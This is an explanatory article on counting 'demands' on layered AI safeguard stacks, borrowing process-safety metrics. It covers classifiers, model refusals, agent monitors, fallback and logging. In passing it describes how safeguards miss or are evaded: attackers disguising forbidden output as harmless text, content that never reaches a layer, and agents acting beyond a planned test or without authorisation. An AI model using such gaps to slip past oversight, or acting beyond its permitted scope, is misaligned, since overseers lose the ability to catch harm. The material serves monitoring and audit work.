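# Defining and normalizing one demand on a layered AI safeguard stack

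## What a demand is and how a layered AI safeguard stack handles a conversation

In process safety, the branch of engineering concerned with fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, a demand is an occasion when a safeguard has to act to prevent harm, whether or not it succeeds. Engineers count demands because a safeguard is idle most of the time, so they judge how often it fails from the occasions when it had to act.

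The same count is useful to anyone who runs or audits a deployed AI system. A developer usually guards a model with several layers: refusals learned in training, classifiers (models that score text for forbidden content) on the input and output, and human review. The system's safeguard stack is all the layers that can stop, change or review what it does in one conversation. A firing is one recorded action by one layer, such as a block or a refusal. A single conversation can set off several layers, or one layer many times, so a total of firings is not yet a count of demands.

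### A demand in a process plant

Suppose a vessel holds gas under pressure, and a control loop normally measures the pressure and adjusts a valve to keep it within limits. The vessel also has a relief valve that should open and vent the gas when the pressure reaches a set point. If the control loop fails and the pressure climbs to that set point, a demand on the relief valve exists. The relief valve meets the demand if it opens, but if it sticks, it has failed on demand and the vessel may burst unless something else relieves the pressure.

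A demand on a safety system counts whether or not the system responds. The *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), lists both a relief valve that opens at its trigger point and one that fails to open there as examples of a demand. The *Safety Instrumented Systems Engineering Handbook* (2017), from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, defines a demand as a condition or event that requires the safety system to act to prevent a hazardous event. This definition depends on the state of the plant, not on what the device does, so it includes the case where the valve stays shut but excludes a shutdown that a faulty instrument sets off, which Kenexis calls a spurious trip.

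The same four cases apply to an AI safeguard. A false alarm occurs when a layer fires on content that the policy allows, and a miss occurs when a layer lets forbidden content through.

| | Harm is on its way | Nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The safeguard acts** | Demand, met | Spurious trip (plant) or false alarm (AI) |
| **The safeguard does not act** | Demand, failed (for a single AI layer, a miss) | Normal running |

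If one layer misses the content, a later layer may still catch it, so the miss does not necessarily mean the whole stack has failed.

The probability of failure on demand, or PFD, is the probability that a safeguard does not perform its function when the plant needs it. From operating records an engineer can estimate it as

PFD = failed demands ÷ all demands

If a company's relief valves worked on 198 demands and failed on 2, the estimated probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 2 ÷ 200, or 0.01. Kenexis sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels (SIL) by tenfold bands of PFD, from SIL 1 (0.1 to 0.01) to SIL 4 (0.0001 to 0.00001). Designers can assign a level without counting demands, because they calculate a PFD from the components' failure rates and the interval between tests. They still need a count of demands to check the calculated PFD against what happens in service.

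Multiplying the rate of demands by the PFD gives the rate of accidents. Kenexis gives one failure in ten years as typical for an instrument loop in a control system. If each such failure puts a demand on a safeguard with a PFD of 0.01, the plant should expect one accident of this kind in a thousand years.

Dividing failures by firings instead of demands gives the wrong failure rate. Suppose an AI stack faces 250 demands in a month, fails on 5 of them and logs 1,000 firings. Its failure rate is 5 ÷ 250, or 0.02. Dividing by firings gives 0.005, which moves the stack from SIL 1 to SIL 2 on the plant engineer's scale even though the stack itself hasn't changed.

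### One request through the stack

A request is one call to the model, normally one user turn or one step of an agent (a model that works through a task with tools). Suppose a user asks for help breaking into a company's network.

The input classifier scores the prompt before the model writes anything. It can block the request or escalate it, which means passing it to a stricter check without stopping it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a documentation page for software developers, describes a fallback, in which a request that a classifier declines can go to another model, usually a less capable one. The developer can let Anthropic pick the substitute according to the policy area, or can name up to three models for the system to try in order. For about an hour afterwards, later requests in the same conversation may go directly to the substitute without running the original model, so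 a user who keeps asking may produce only one recorded decline.

If the prompt passes, the model itself may decline. Unlike a stop by a classifier, this refusal is text that the model writes. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's stop reaches the developer with its own code, while a model refusal arrives as an ordinary answer, which makes it harder to log. The point at which the model declines can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the company's preparations to release its GPT-6 Astra model, describes a more conservative boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk.

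An output classifier scores the reply while the model is writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement for it, an exchange classifier that judges the reply together with the prompt. Attackers had got models to disguise their output, for instance by calling chemical reagents food flavourings, and a classifier that read only the reply could not detect this. The exchange classifier first scores the prompt by itself, then scores the reply in batches of tokens, the word fragments in which a model produces text. It can stop a reply midway, so the user may already have part of it.

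OpenAI adds a further check for agents, a monitor on Astra that examines the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised behaviour. This hazard can come from the model itself, without a malicious user. When the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before the work continues. A task run through the API stops altogether. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

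Human review usually comes last. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, cites Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, where authorised employees assess flagged content when the automated classification is not confident enough or the context is complex. Depending on how serious the case is, a developer can end the session, suspend the account or contact law enforcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, gives a good reason to keep a layer that examines more than single requests. A user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools into a harmful workflow that no single request reveals.

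### Layers in series and layers side by side

Some layers run in sequence, so each receives only what the previous one passed on. If an input classifier blocks a prompt, the model never receives it, and no one learns whether the model would have refused. If the model refuses, the output classifier has only a harmless reply to score. In both cases the log records one firing, and the fact that the later layer did not fire is no evidence of its quality.

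Developers also deliberately put safeguards in series to save compute. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues starts with a probe, a classifier that uses very little compute because it works on the model's internal activations. The probe monitors every exchange and sends those that score above a threshold to a larger classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the larger classifier at 0.45. The team ran this system for a month from December 2025 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or about 5,500 escalations and 50 flags per 100,000 exchanges. Someone reporting "safeguard triggers" could truthfully give either number, even though the first is 110 times the second.

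Designs also differ in which requests a cheap check hands to an expensive one. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes two consistent ways to chain the checks. Under "confirm", the expensive check receives what the cheap one flagged, and the system flags a request only if both do. Under "screen", the expensive check receives what the cheap one let through, and the system flags a request if either does. A large number of handovers therefore means a lot of suspicious traffic under "confirm" but the opposite under "screen", where the requests handed over are those that looked harmless.

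A layer's figures also depend on its position in the stack. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a study of a layered gateway that screens AI agents' tool calls for injected instructions, treats how much traffic reaches a resource-intensive stage, and the malicious share of that traffic, as properties of the stage's position rather than of how well it classifies. Moving a classifier from the front of a stack to the back can therefore greatly change how many times it fires, even if the classifier stays the same.

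Other layers run side by side on the same content. Two classifiers that score the same reply can both fire on it, so the log records two firings for one demand. Designers accept this duplication because one layer may catch what the other misses, but the benefit depends on how much their errors overlap. If each layer misses one forbidden text in ten, both miss one in a hundred when their errors are independent, but one in ten when they fail on the same texts. In the latter case, the second layer adds firings without catching any more forbidden texts.

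Plant engineers call this problem common-cause failure, in which a single event disables two devices, and they keep safety systems physically and functionally separate from ordinary controls. AI developers similarly try to make their layers less statistically correlated. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and an external classifier were less correlated than the scores of two external classifiers. Less correlated layers are still not independent, though, and multiplying their miss rates as if they were would overstate the stack's reliability.

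### When the sensor is also the safeguard

A relief valve responds to pressure, which exists whether or not the valve works, so a separate gauge can show that the pressure passed the set point while the valve stayed shut. The safety instrumented systems that Kenexis describes divide the job among a sensor that measures, a logic solver that decides and a final element, such as a valve, that acts. An AI layer usually has no such division. A classifier produces a score for a text, and that score is both the measurement and the basis for stopping the answer. When the classifier misses something, its log records an ordinary conversation, so failed demands are the least likely to appear in a record of firings.

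The set point also has a different basis. A relief valve's set point comes from a physical limit of the vessel, whereas Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds for several of their classifiers so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This is a sensible way to limit false alarms and compare systems fairly, but it fixes in advance roughly how often the layer will fire on everyday traffic, so the firing rate is partly the designer's choice.

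Their results show that the number of firings can be a poor measure of danger. With the same setting on WildChat, an older pair of input and output classifiers refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Testers found serious weaknesses at a rate of 0.019 per thousand attempts against the older pair and 0.009 against the exchange classifier. The two systems guarded different models during these attacks, but the team considers that difference minor. The better safeguard therefore fired about half as often, and a reader who counted firings as demands would have wrongly concluded that users had become less dangerous.

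A model refusal is even weaker evidence. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of genetic sequence screening, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 would not engage at all with 83% of toxin sequences and 38% of benign ones. Counting those refusals as detections, instead of leaving them out, changes the measured detection rate by an order of magnitude. The refusals correlate with hazard, but they do not establish that the model examined the sequence and found a hazard.

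Testing removes part of the difficulty, because a tester who writes the forbidden prompts knows how many demands there were, just as a technician does when raising the pressure on a relief valve by hand. OpenAI scored Astra's refusals, without the other layers, at 0.998 for safe responses to severe biology prompts, and reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around safeguards. As failure rates, these results are 0.2% and 8.5% for the same layer of the same model. The two tests differ both in subject and in how much effort went into defeating the safeguard. Unlike a pressure test on a valve, a test of an AI safeguard has to account for users who search for weak spots, and a failure rate from one mix of prompts may not apply to another.

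In live traffic, the closest thing to a separate gauge is reviewing stored conversations later, including those that no layer flagged. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this retrospective analysis for finding patterns that real-time detection missed, and notes that keeping the logs raises privacy concerns. This analysis is slower than a gauge, and people or models still have to judge the text.

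### Published counting rules for AI safeguards

The process industry has written guidance on what a demand is, but the closest AI documents do not give a rule for counting demands. The Frontier Model Forum's chapter on detection and intervention lists what a developer can do about suspect content, from blocking or modifying a response to calling the police, but gives no rule for deciding when several interventions belong to one event. Anthropic advises developers to monitor how often refusals occur but does not specify a unit. Cunningham and colleagues define their own measure for comparing classifiers, the proportion of queries refused, which treats every query as separate.

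OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. A shared rating would help compare attacks, but it would not by itself settle how many demands to count when an attacker rewords the same attack twenty times. There may still be a rule from a regulator or from a standards body such as ISO or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A developer that follows only the guidance described here has to write its own definition of a demand and publish it next to the count.

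## Deciding which events count as a demand

A developer that writes its own definition of a demand can base it on what the safeguards did, what the conversation contained, or how far forbidden content got through the stack. The same traffic gives a different count under each approach.

### Three definitions and four test cases

The simplest method is counting by firing, where a demand exists whenever any layer acts. The log already records these actions, so nobody has to read the conversation.

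When counting by condition, a demand exists whenever forbidden content is present, whether or not a layer acts. "Present" has to cover requests as well as replies, because a good safeguard often prevents the forbidden reply from being written. The condition therefore holds when a user asks for something the policy forbids, or when the model starts to write or do such a thing unasked, as an agent might.

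Counting by layer reached gives each layer its own total. A layer faces a demand when forbidden content gets past every earlier layer. If the input classifier blocks a forbidden prompt, that is a demand on the input classifier but not on the output classifier, which never had to act. Harmless content doesn't count, because the output classifier would then face a demand on almost every request, since it receives the harmless traffic that earlier layers let through.

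Suppose a stack consists of an input classifier, the model's own refusals and an output classifier, and a reviewer later reads a sample of conversations. Four events occur:

| | By firing | By condition | By layer reached, at the output classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct block:** the input classifier stops a forbidden prompt | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **False alarm:** the input classifier stops an allowed prompt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
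| **Miss:** a forbidden exchange passes every layer, and the reviewer finds it a week later | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Cleared escalation:** the input classifier passes an allowed prompt to a stricter check, which clears it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Counting by firing and counting by condition give similar totals, but the two counts share only one event, the correct block. The count by firing includes two events in which nothing was wrong and omits the one in which the stack failed. These errors partly cancel, so a plausible total is not evidence that the count is right.

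The cleared escalation has the least stable count of the four. It adds two firings instead of one if the log also records the stricter check's verdict. If the stricter check was wrong to clear the prompt, the event is a miss and belongs in the count by condition, but the check's own log can't be used to determine whether it was wrong.

### One month of traffic, counted two ways

In Cunningham and colleagues' shadow deployment, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, 110 times the roughly 0.05% that the full system flagged for refusal. This gap results from the design. Escalation does not itself refuse anything, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, and a classifier that uses little compute is good enough. At least 99% of escalations ended without a flag.

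Neither figure counts demands by condition. Some of the 50 flags per 100,000 exchanges may have been false alarms, and some of the 94,500 exchanges that the first stage never escalated may have contained forbidden content. The true number of demands could lie between the two figures or outside that range.

A strict count of actions would be zero for a layer in shadow mode, which records verdicts without acting on them. In a similar example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a reactor's protection system counts as validly actuated because the signals came from actual plant conditions, even though only the control logic may have changed position. By the same reasoning, a shadow verdict on content that is in fact forbidden indicates a real demand. Whether the stack met that demand depends on the layers that were live at the time.

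The choice of definition can also reverse a trend. An earlier two-stage system from the same team sent about 10% of traffic to its second stage and refused 0.036% of production traffic. In the later system, escalations fell by 45% while refusals rose by 39%. A developer would report that dangerous use had nearly halved if it counted escalations as demands, but that it had risen sharply if it counted refusals. The team tested the two systems on different models, so the traffic may have differed. But the designers' settings could produce such a change even if users behaved the same way. For the earlier system, the team set the first-stage threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of its internal attack examples, and accepted whatever volume of escalations followed.

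### The main objection to each definition

Counting a demand each time a safeguard fires makes the count depend on the safeguard's threshold. If a developer makes a classifier more sensitive, the count goes up even if users behave as before. The developer knows when it changed the threshold, so it can run the old and new settings over the same stored traffic, measure the jump and adjust the series. This works within one company, provided the company keeps the traffic, but it doesn't help someone comparing two companies, and it doesn't account for events the safeguards miss. A manager can also lower the count by adjusting a setting, so the count does not meet the CCPS criterion that a safety indicator be independent of pressure to achieve a specific outcome.

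A count by condition requires people, or a model that people have checked, to label conversations as forbidden or allowed. No developer can label all its traffic, but a sample is enough for an estimate, though it may be rough. Suppose a stack handles a million exchanges and fires on 500 of them. Reviewers read all 500 and agree that 300 contained forbidden content. They also read a random sample of 10,000 exchanges on which no layer fired and find forbidden content in one. Because they read about one in a hundred of these exchanges, that one miss represents about 100, and the estimate is 300 + 100 = 400 demands.

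That estimate is weak because it rests on one discovered miss. A 95% confidence interval for the misses runs from about 3 to about 560, so the total could be roughly 300 to 860. Reviewers can improve the estimate by reading more of the exchanges where misses are likely. In a system like that of Cunningham and colleagues, a million exchanges would include about 54,500 that the first stage escalated and the second stage cleared. If reviewers read 10,000 of those, each miss they find represents about five exchanges instead of a hundred. They still need to sample the remaining traffic at a lower rate, because it will contain any misses that the first stage did not escalate.

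Labelling also depends on a threshold. When Cunningham and colleagues graded replies to their testers, they treated a reply as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as a reply from a model without safeguards. A different cut-off would have changed the count. But the developer can publish the labelling standard and keep it fixed while the classifiers change, which is an advantage over using a classifier's threshold. CCPS also wants different trained people to get the same result from the same event. A developer can test this by having two reviewers label part of the sample independently and publishing how often they agree.

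If demands are counted by the layer an event reaches, the count depends on the order of the layers. Goteti (2017), in *Key Performance Indicators (KPI) for installed SIS*, a presentation on safety instrumented systems, gives an example from a plant. A controller holds a vessel at 3 bar. If the pressure reaches 3.75 bar, an automatic trip shuts off the inlet, and at 4 bar a relief valve opens. The controller fails about once in ten years. Before the plant had the trip, each failure was a demand on the relief valve. Goteti calculates a probability of failure on demand of about 0.044 for the trip, so with the trip in place the same relief valve faces 0.1 × 0.044 = 0.0044 demands a year, or one in about 227 years.

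This dependence is useful to a plant engineer. Goteti tracks the trip and the relief valve as separate indicators because the trip acts only if the controller has failed, and the valve opens only if both the controller and the trip have failed. CCPS says more generally that weak systems place demands on later layers. A developer could therefore treat a rising count of demands on an output classifier as a sign that the input classifier or the model's refusals have got worse.

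That inference does not hold when the earlier layer was never meant to handle the event. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that a plant's safety system responds both when the control system fails and when something happens that the control system does not manage, such as a fire. Layers in an AI stack also differ in scope. The classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a request for malware passes them by design and reaches the next layer even though nothing has failed. A developer that publishes counts by layer should therefore state the order and scope of its layers, and start a new series when either changes.

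Counting by condition is the best basis for a headline figure. It includes misses, which a developer needs to calculate a probability of failure on demand, and the count does not change when engineers retune or rearrange the layers. It does change when the policy changes, so developers need to state which version of the policy reviewers applied. Firings are still worth publishing beside it, since they take almost no effort to collect and show what users experienced. Counts by layer reached use the same labels as the count by condition and mainly help the engineers who maintain the stack.

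A workable rule is to count a demand when, in live use, a user asks for something the policy forbids because it could cause harm, or the model starts to produce or do such a thing. The event counts whether or not any layer acts.

### What the process industry counts

CCPS classifies a demand as a challenge to a safety system, which is one kind of near miss. For mechanical shutdown systems, it counts each time a valid signal calls on the system, whether or not the device responds. For safety instrumented systems, its examples include activations after an out-of-range reading, such as a compressor shutting down on a high liquid level, and every failure to operate when a demand occurs. These rules count demands by condition, with the valid signal as evidence that the condition existed. In an AI stack, a reviewer's label has to replace that signal.

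Unlike CCPS, an AI developer should count every failed demand in the same total, including those that led to serious harm, and record severity separately. CCPS sorts events into four tiers, with the most serious releases in Tier 1 and near misses in Tier 3. A failed demand is a near miss only if the resulting event stays below the thresholds for Tiers 1 and 2, so counting only Tier 3 demands would leave out the worst failures and make the safeguards look better than they are.

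The main industry standard, the American Petroleum Institute's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (API RP 754), uses the same tiers. Its third edition came out in August 2021. CCPS and API reviewed their guidance together, and CCPS describes the 2021 editions as consistent with each other. The framework has also spread to oil and gas production. According to IOGP's *Enhancing Process Safety in Upstream Operations*, the third edition of the producers' association's recommended practice builds on API's definitions.

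API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use at individual facilities. Demands are a Tier 3 indicator, so the process industry counts them mainly for each site's own management. A site can still track its own trend if its counting rule differs slightly from other sites' rules. An AI developer that publishes a count of demands invites comparison with other developers, so it needs a more precise written rule than a refinery does.

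CCPS also excludes from the count mechanical shutdown systems that protect equipment and have no related role in preventing a loss of containment, meaning an escape of hazardous material. For example, a trip that saves a compressor from damage counts only if it also prevents a gas release.

CCPS separately lists failures that technicians find during tests. It classifies a relief valve that fails at its set point on the test bench as a near miss in the management system, along with a detector found defective during a routine inspection. Nobody in the plant was in danger when the valve failed, but the finding is still evidence about the valve.

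Under the US nuclear reporting rule in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, a plant must report any event that actuates one of the listed safety systems, manually or automatically, unless the actuation was "part of a pre-planned sequence" during testing or reactor operation. False alarms (invalid actuations) are exempt only in limited circumstances, such as when the system was properly out of service. The nuclear rule therefore comes closer than the CCPS rule to counting every firing, and an AI developer that follows CCPS in excluding false alarms from demands has a good precedent for still reporting them.

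### Tests, false alarms and commercial blocks

A developer's own attack tests can easily outnumber the real demands on its system. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that testers made about 198,000 attempts against their production-grade system. If the system had flagged every attempt, it would have produced as many flags as 396 million ordinary queries would at the 0.05% rate. Developers should therefore exclude red-team and evaluation traffic from the count of live demands. They should report it in a separate table, because testers know what they asked for and can measure failures directly.

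The nuclear wording sets a practical boundary by excluding events that someone planned in advance as tests. A researcher who attacks the public product without arranging it beforehand creates a demand, however good the motive, because the stack has to act just as it would against a criminal. The exclusion covers only events that are "part of" a planned sequence, so if an agent under evaluation goes outside the planned test and starts to act on someone else's real system, that action is a demand even though the evaluation is not. Developers should mark test accounts before the tests begin, because if they can do so afterwards, someone will be tempted to relabel an embarrassing miss as a test.

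A count of demands should list false alarms separately, preferably for each policy area. Anthropic states in its documentation that benign cybersecurity work can trigger its "cyber" category and that beneficial life-sciences work can trigger "bio". Its billing rules suggest that false alarms are more common in some categories than in others. As of September 2026, the company charges for a refusal that arrives before any output only in "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction", which it describes as the categories where it measures low volumes of false positives. A developer that applied the false-alarm rate from a sample of one category to refusals in every category would probably get the total wrong.

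Two of those categories raise a question that CCPS settles for compressors, which is whether a trip that protects only the company's own equipment counts as a demand. "Frontier_llm" covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts under its commercial terms. Refusing such a request is equivalent to an equipment-only trip. The same classifiers and refusal code may handle it, but the refusal does not prevent harm to anyone outside the company in the sense that a demand requires, so it should go in a separate commercial count.

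"Reasoning_extraction" is harder to classify. It covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. The category looks commercial because a competitor could use that text to train its own model. However, Anthropic charges for refusals in this category, and it says it charges for refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. This is weak evidence of a safety purpose, since Anthropic also charges for "frontier_llm" refusals. Under the CCPS test, "reasoning_extraction" refusals would count as demands if the category had any related role in preventing harm.

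These refusals are better kept separate for now because their usual causes are ordinary. Anthropic reports that they usually come from prompts that ask the model to put its reasoning in the output, such as in a "reasoning" field in a structured reply. The request can be in a system prompt or a tool description that the end user never sees. A single developer with a badly worded template could generate thousands of refusals in a day without anyone attempting anything harmful. A published count can show "reasoning_extraction" on its own line, so readers who disagree with the classification can add it back.

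Anthropic's system returns an empty category value when a refusal does not map to a named policy area, and the company describes this as normal and permanent. Developers should send these refusals to a reviewer or report them as unclassified. If a developer quietly drops them, its total depends on how complete its list of categories is.

### Fallback

A fallback counts as one demand if the original request was forbidden, even though two models handled it. Anthropic sets safeguards for each model according to its capability, so a weaker model may be allowed to answer a request that a stronger one must refuse. The reviewer should therefore judge the request by the policy for the model the user asked for. If that policy forbids the request and the substitute's answer stays within the substitute's own policy, the stack has met the demand, because it withheld the stronger model's help. If the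 substitute's answer violates the substitute's own policy, the stack has failed.

When the original request was harmless, the fallback is a false alarm. The user still gets an answer and so loses less than with a plain refusal, which is why it makes sense to record false alarms with a fallback separately from those without one.

Sometimes the substitute model is too busy to respond, and the user gets the original refusal. This changes the user's experience but not the number of demands. If the original model is overloaded or returns a server error, that is not a firing, because no safeguard has acted. Anthropic's system does not start a fallback in such cases.

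When later turns go straight to the fallback model, the record shows that it answered, but no model declined anything on those turns, so there is no safeguard trigger to count. Counting every fallback answer as a trigger would turn one refusal and ten harmless follow-up questions into eleven triggers. The reviewer should judge each later request by its content. A harmless question is not a demand, while another forbidden request meets the condition again, and whether it adds to the total depends on the rule for repeats.

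### Partial and safe completions

An output classifier that stops a reply midway has responded to a demand, but it may have responded late. In one of their offline comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues graded the whole reply for harmfulness and treated the attack as defeated if the classifier flagged the reply at any point. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. The rule is reasonable for comparing classifiers under identical conditions, but it is too generous for counting what happened to real users, because a flag on the last line of a dangerous answer would count as a success for the classifier.

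A better rule is to judge the text that the user received. The stack met the demand if that text contains nothing forbidden, and failed if it contains enough to break the policy, even though a layer fired. The developer can use a grading standard such as the half-of-the-criteria test to define "enough", if the standard is fixed in advance.

The way an application delivers its answers affects the result. If it streams them, the user has already received whatever the model wrote before the stop. If it waits for the complete reply and has a fallback model, Anthropic's system omits the declining model's partial text, and the user sees only the fallback model's answer. The same classifier, firing at the same word, can therefore fail in a streaming application and succeed in one that waits, so the record has to show which mode was in use.

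A safe completion is a reply in which the model helps as far as the policy allows and leaves out the rest. Suppose a user asks how a poison affects the body and how to make it. The model explains the symptoms and treatment but not how to make the poison. No classifier fires, and the reply may contain no sentence that looks like a refusal. Defined by condition, this is still a demand, and the model met it, because the user asked for something forbidden and did not get it. A developer that counts only blocks and refusals would miss these cases, and its count of demands would fall if it trained its model to reply more helpfully.

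If the user had asked only about symptoms and treatment, there would be no demand, even if the model's answer was cautious. Reviewers should label the request before they read the reply, because a cautious reply can lead them to assume the question was dangerous.

### Human review

A review triggered by a classifier's flag on a conversation is another firing within the same demand. The demand is real if the reviewer agrees with the flag. Otherwise, the flag was a false alarm, regardless of how much time the reviewer spent on it.

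Reviewing a randomly sampled conversation is a measurement, so the review does not count as a demand. If the reviewer finds forbidden content that every layer let through, the developer should count a failed demand and date it to the conversation, not the review. Otherwise, a company that doubled its review team in June would appear to have had more failures that month only because it found more of them.

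If a random review of stored conversations finds a request that the safeguards missed, that request counts as a live demand because a real user made it. CCPS lists bench tests separately, such as a test of a relief valve where the technician creates the pressure.

Cases found by the two kinds of review also have to be counted differently. Each confirmed case counts as one when reviewers read every flagged conversation, but represents about a hundred when they read a random one in a hundred of the unflagged conversations. A developer that added the two counts without weighting them would understate its misses about a hundredfold. The record for each reviewed conversation therefore has to include the reason for the review and, for a random sample, the conversation's chance of being chosen.

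## Recording what each layer did, including refusals the model writes as ordinary text

A reviewer can apply a counting rule only if the log links each conversation to what every layer did with it. This is hard because a layer that never received a request leaves no verdict, and a refusal the model writes in its own words looks like any other reply to a program.

### The event record

One workable design is to log a row for each layer on each request, including layers that let the content through. Without those rows, nobody can tell a layer that approved a request from one that never received it. A busy service can keep a random 1% of these rows, as long as it also records the sampling rate.

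| Field | Contents | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifiers** | Request, conversation and account; for agents, also which agent made the call | Two firings on one request look like two events |
| **Layer and version** | The layer's name, its version and threshold, and the policy version | A new threshold looks like a change in users |
| **Verdict** | Passed, flagged, failed to run or not reached, with any score | A layer that never ran looks like one that approved |
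| **Action** | None, block, refusal, escalation or fallback | A shadow verdict looks like a block |
| **Harm category** | The policy area, or "none given" | Commercial blocks mix with safety blocks |
| **Time** | When the layer started and finished | Nobody can reconstruct the order of the layers |
| **Content** | The text, or a pointer to it | Nobody can label or rerun the request |

Suppose a user asks an assistant for code that exploits a flaw in a web server. The rows for that request might look like this:

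| Time | Layer | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11.0 | Input classifier, version 7 | Flagged, "cyber", score 0.62 | Escalation |
| 10:02:11.2 | Stricter check, version 3 | Passed | None |
| 10:02:13.5 | Model | Declined in text | Refusal |
| 10:02:13.6 | Output classifier, version 7 | Passed | None |

These rows contain two firings, the escalation and the refusal, for one demand, which the stack met. If the log had no row for the model, the request would look like a false alarm that the stricter check had cleared.

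OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what a program does, already gives software teams a format for nested records of this kind. Its basic unit, the span, is a timed record of one operation and can contain other spans. For model calls, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists a conversation identifier, a response identifier, the models requested and used, and the reasons generation stopped. It has no field for a safeguard's verdict on the call.

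Microsoft's own OpenTelemetry package adds a guardrail span inside the span of the call it protects. When several checks run in a chain on one call, this nesting ties all their firings to the same request. A check can also report more than one problem, and Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* gives each finding its own risk category and severity, and optionally a score and a policy identifier. A check that finds both hate speech and a threat in one prompt would produce one guardrail span with two findings, so anyone who counts findings would count that firing twice.

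Microsoft's guardrail record requires only two fields, the type of content being checked and the decision. The versions of the check and the policy are optional, so a team that adopts the format should require them itself. The team should also keep every decision a check makes, not only the final one, because the package lets a program update the decision while the check is still running. In Microsoft's example, the decision changes from "allow" to "deny".

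NVIDIA's *Span Reference* describes a similar structure for NeMo Guardrails, a software library that puts checks called rails around a model. Each rail that runs gets a span with its type, name and a marker for whether it stopped the request. In the library's newer, experimental engine, a rail that passes a request leaves the marker blank, and a rail that does not run has no span. One kind of standalone check in that engine produces no spans even when it runs, so its firings need a separate log.

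Both NVIDIA's library and the OpenTelemetry conventions omit message text by default because it can contain sensitive data. Microsoft's package offers a hash of the input, a short code computed from the text. A hash can show that two prompts were identical, but it doesn't give a reviewer text to label or a model text to answer. A reasonable compromise is to store verdicts for all traffic and full text for a random sample, with restricted access and a fixed deletion date.

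### What the providers return

A deployer (a company that builds a product on another company's model) can record only what the provider's interface returns. The table below compares five services, based on Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, OpenAI's *Response object* and *Cybersecurity checks*, Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations*, Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* and AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics*.

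| Service | Stopped prompt | Stopped reply | Model's own refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | Successful response with stop reason "refusal" | The same, possibly after partial text | Ordinary text |
| **OpenAI** | For cyber, an error with the code "cyber_policy" | Response marked incomplete, reason "content_filter"; for cyber, an error during the stream | A separate content type, "refusal" |
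| **Azure OpenAI** | Error 400 | "Filtered" set to true for a category | Outside the filter annotations |
| **Gemini** | A block reason and no reply | A finish reason such as "SAFETY", with the text removed | No code of its own |
| **Amazon Bedrock Guardrails** | Adds one to a count of interventions on inputs | Adds one to a count of interventions on outputs | Outside the count |

The same status code can mean different things on different services. A classifier stop on Claude returns HTTP code 200, the web's code for success, so a monitor that checks only for errors will miss it. In a batch job, Anthropic reports a refused request as "succeeded". Microsoft says Azure returns a 400 error when its filter classifies a prompt as unsafe. Claude also returns 400, but for misplaced tool results and other input that fails validation or copyright checks. Counting Claude's 400 errors as safeguard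 stops would therefore include coding mistakes and leave out the classifier stops.

Anthropic's documents conflict on how refusals written by the model are reported. As of November 2026, Anthropic lists three types of refusal: classifier stops with the stop reason "refusal", validation failures with a 400 code, and model refusals as standard text. In June, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide on Anthropic's website, that classifier blocks and model refusals both appear as "refusal", with the category identifying the classifier. The interface may have changed in between, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. The later documentation is the better guide for new logs, but a deployer can check it by sending prompts that the model reliably declines and no classifier covers. In logs from the summer, the refusals without a category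 are the doubtful ones, because some may be the model's own.

In Anthropic's service for hosted agents, a refused turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", which normally marks a finished answer. The field with the refusal details can also be empty. Anthropic tells deployers to check both fields and treat the turn as refused if either contains "refusal".

A fallback can also hide a refusal from a simple log. If the substitute model answers, the final response has an ordinary stop reason and no refusal details. The declined attempt still appears in the "usage.iterations" list, where Anthropic records every model that ran on the request. Bricken and colleagues recommend building usage statistics from this list, which also identifies later turns that went straight to the substitute, and this matters when counting repeats. They also warn that retry buttons and continuations after a tool call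 often build their own requests and can omit the fallback setting. The same code paths can easily bypass a logger, so it is safest to record events at a single gateway that all requests pass through.

The list of harm categories changes as well. The June guide gave three categories for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's current list has five. A chart of refusals by category could seem to show two new kinds of misuse in the autumn when only the labels were new. The written explanation that comes with a refusal can also change, so the record should store the category code and the date.

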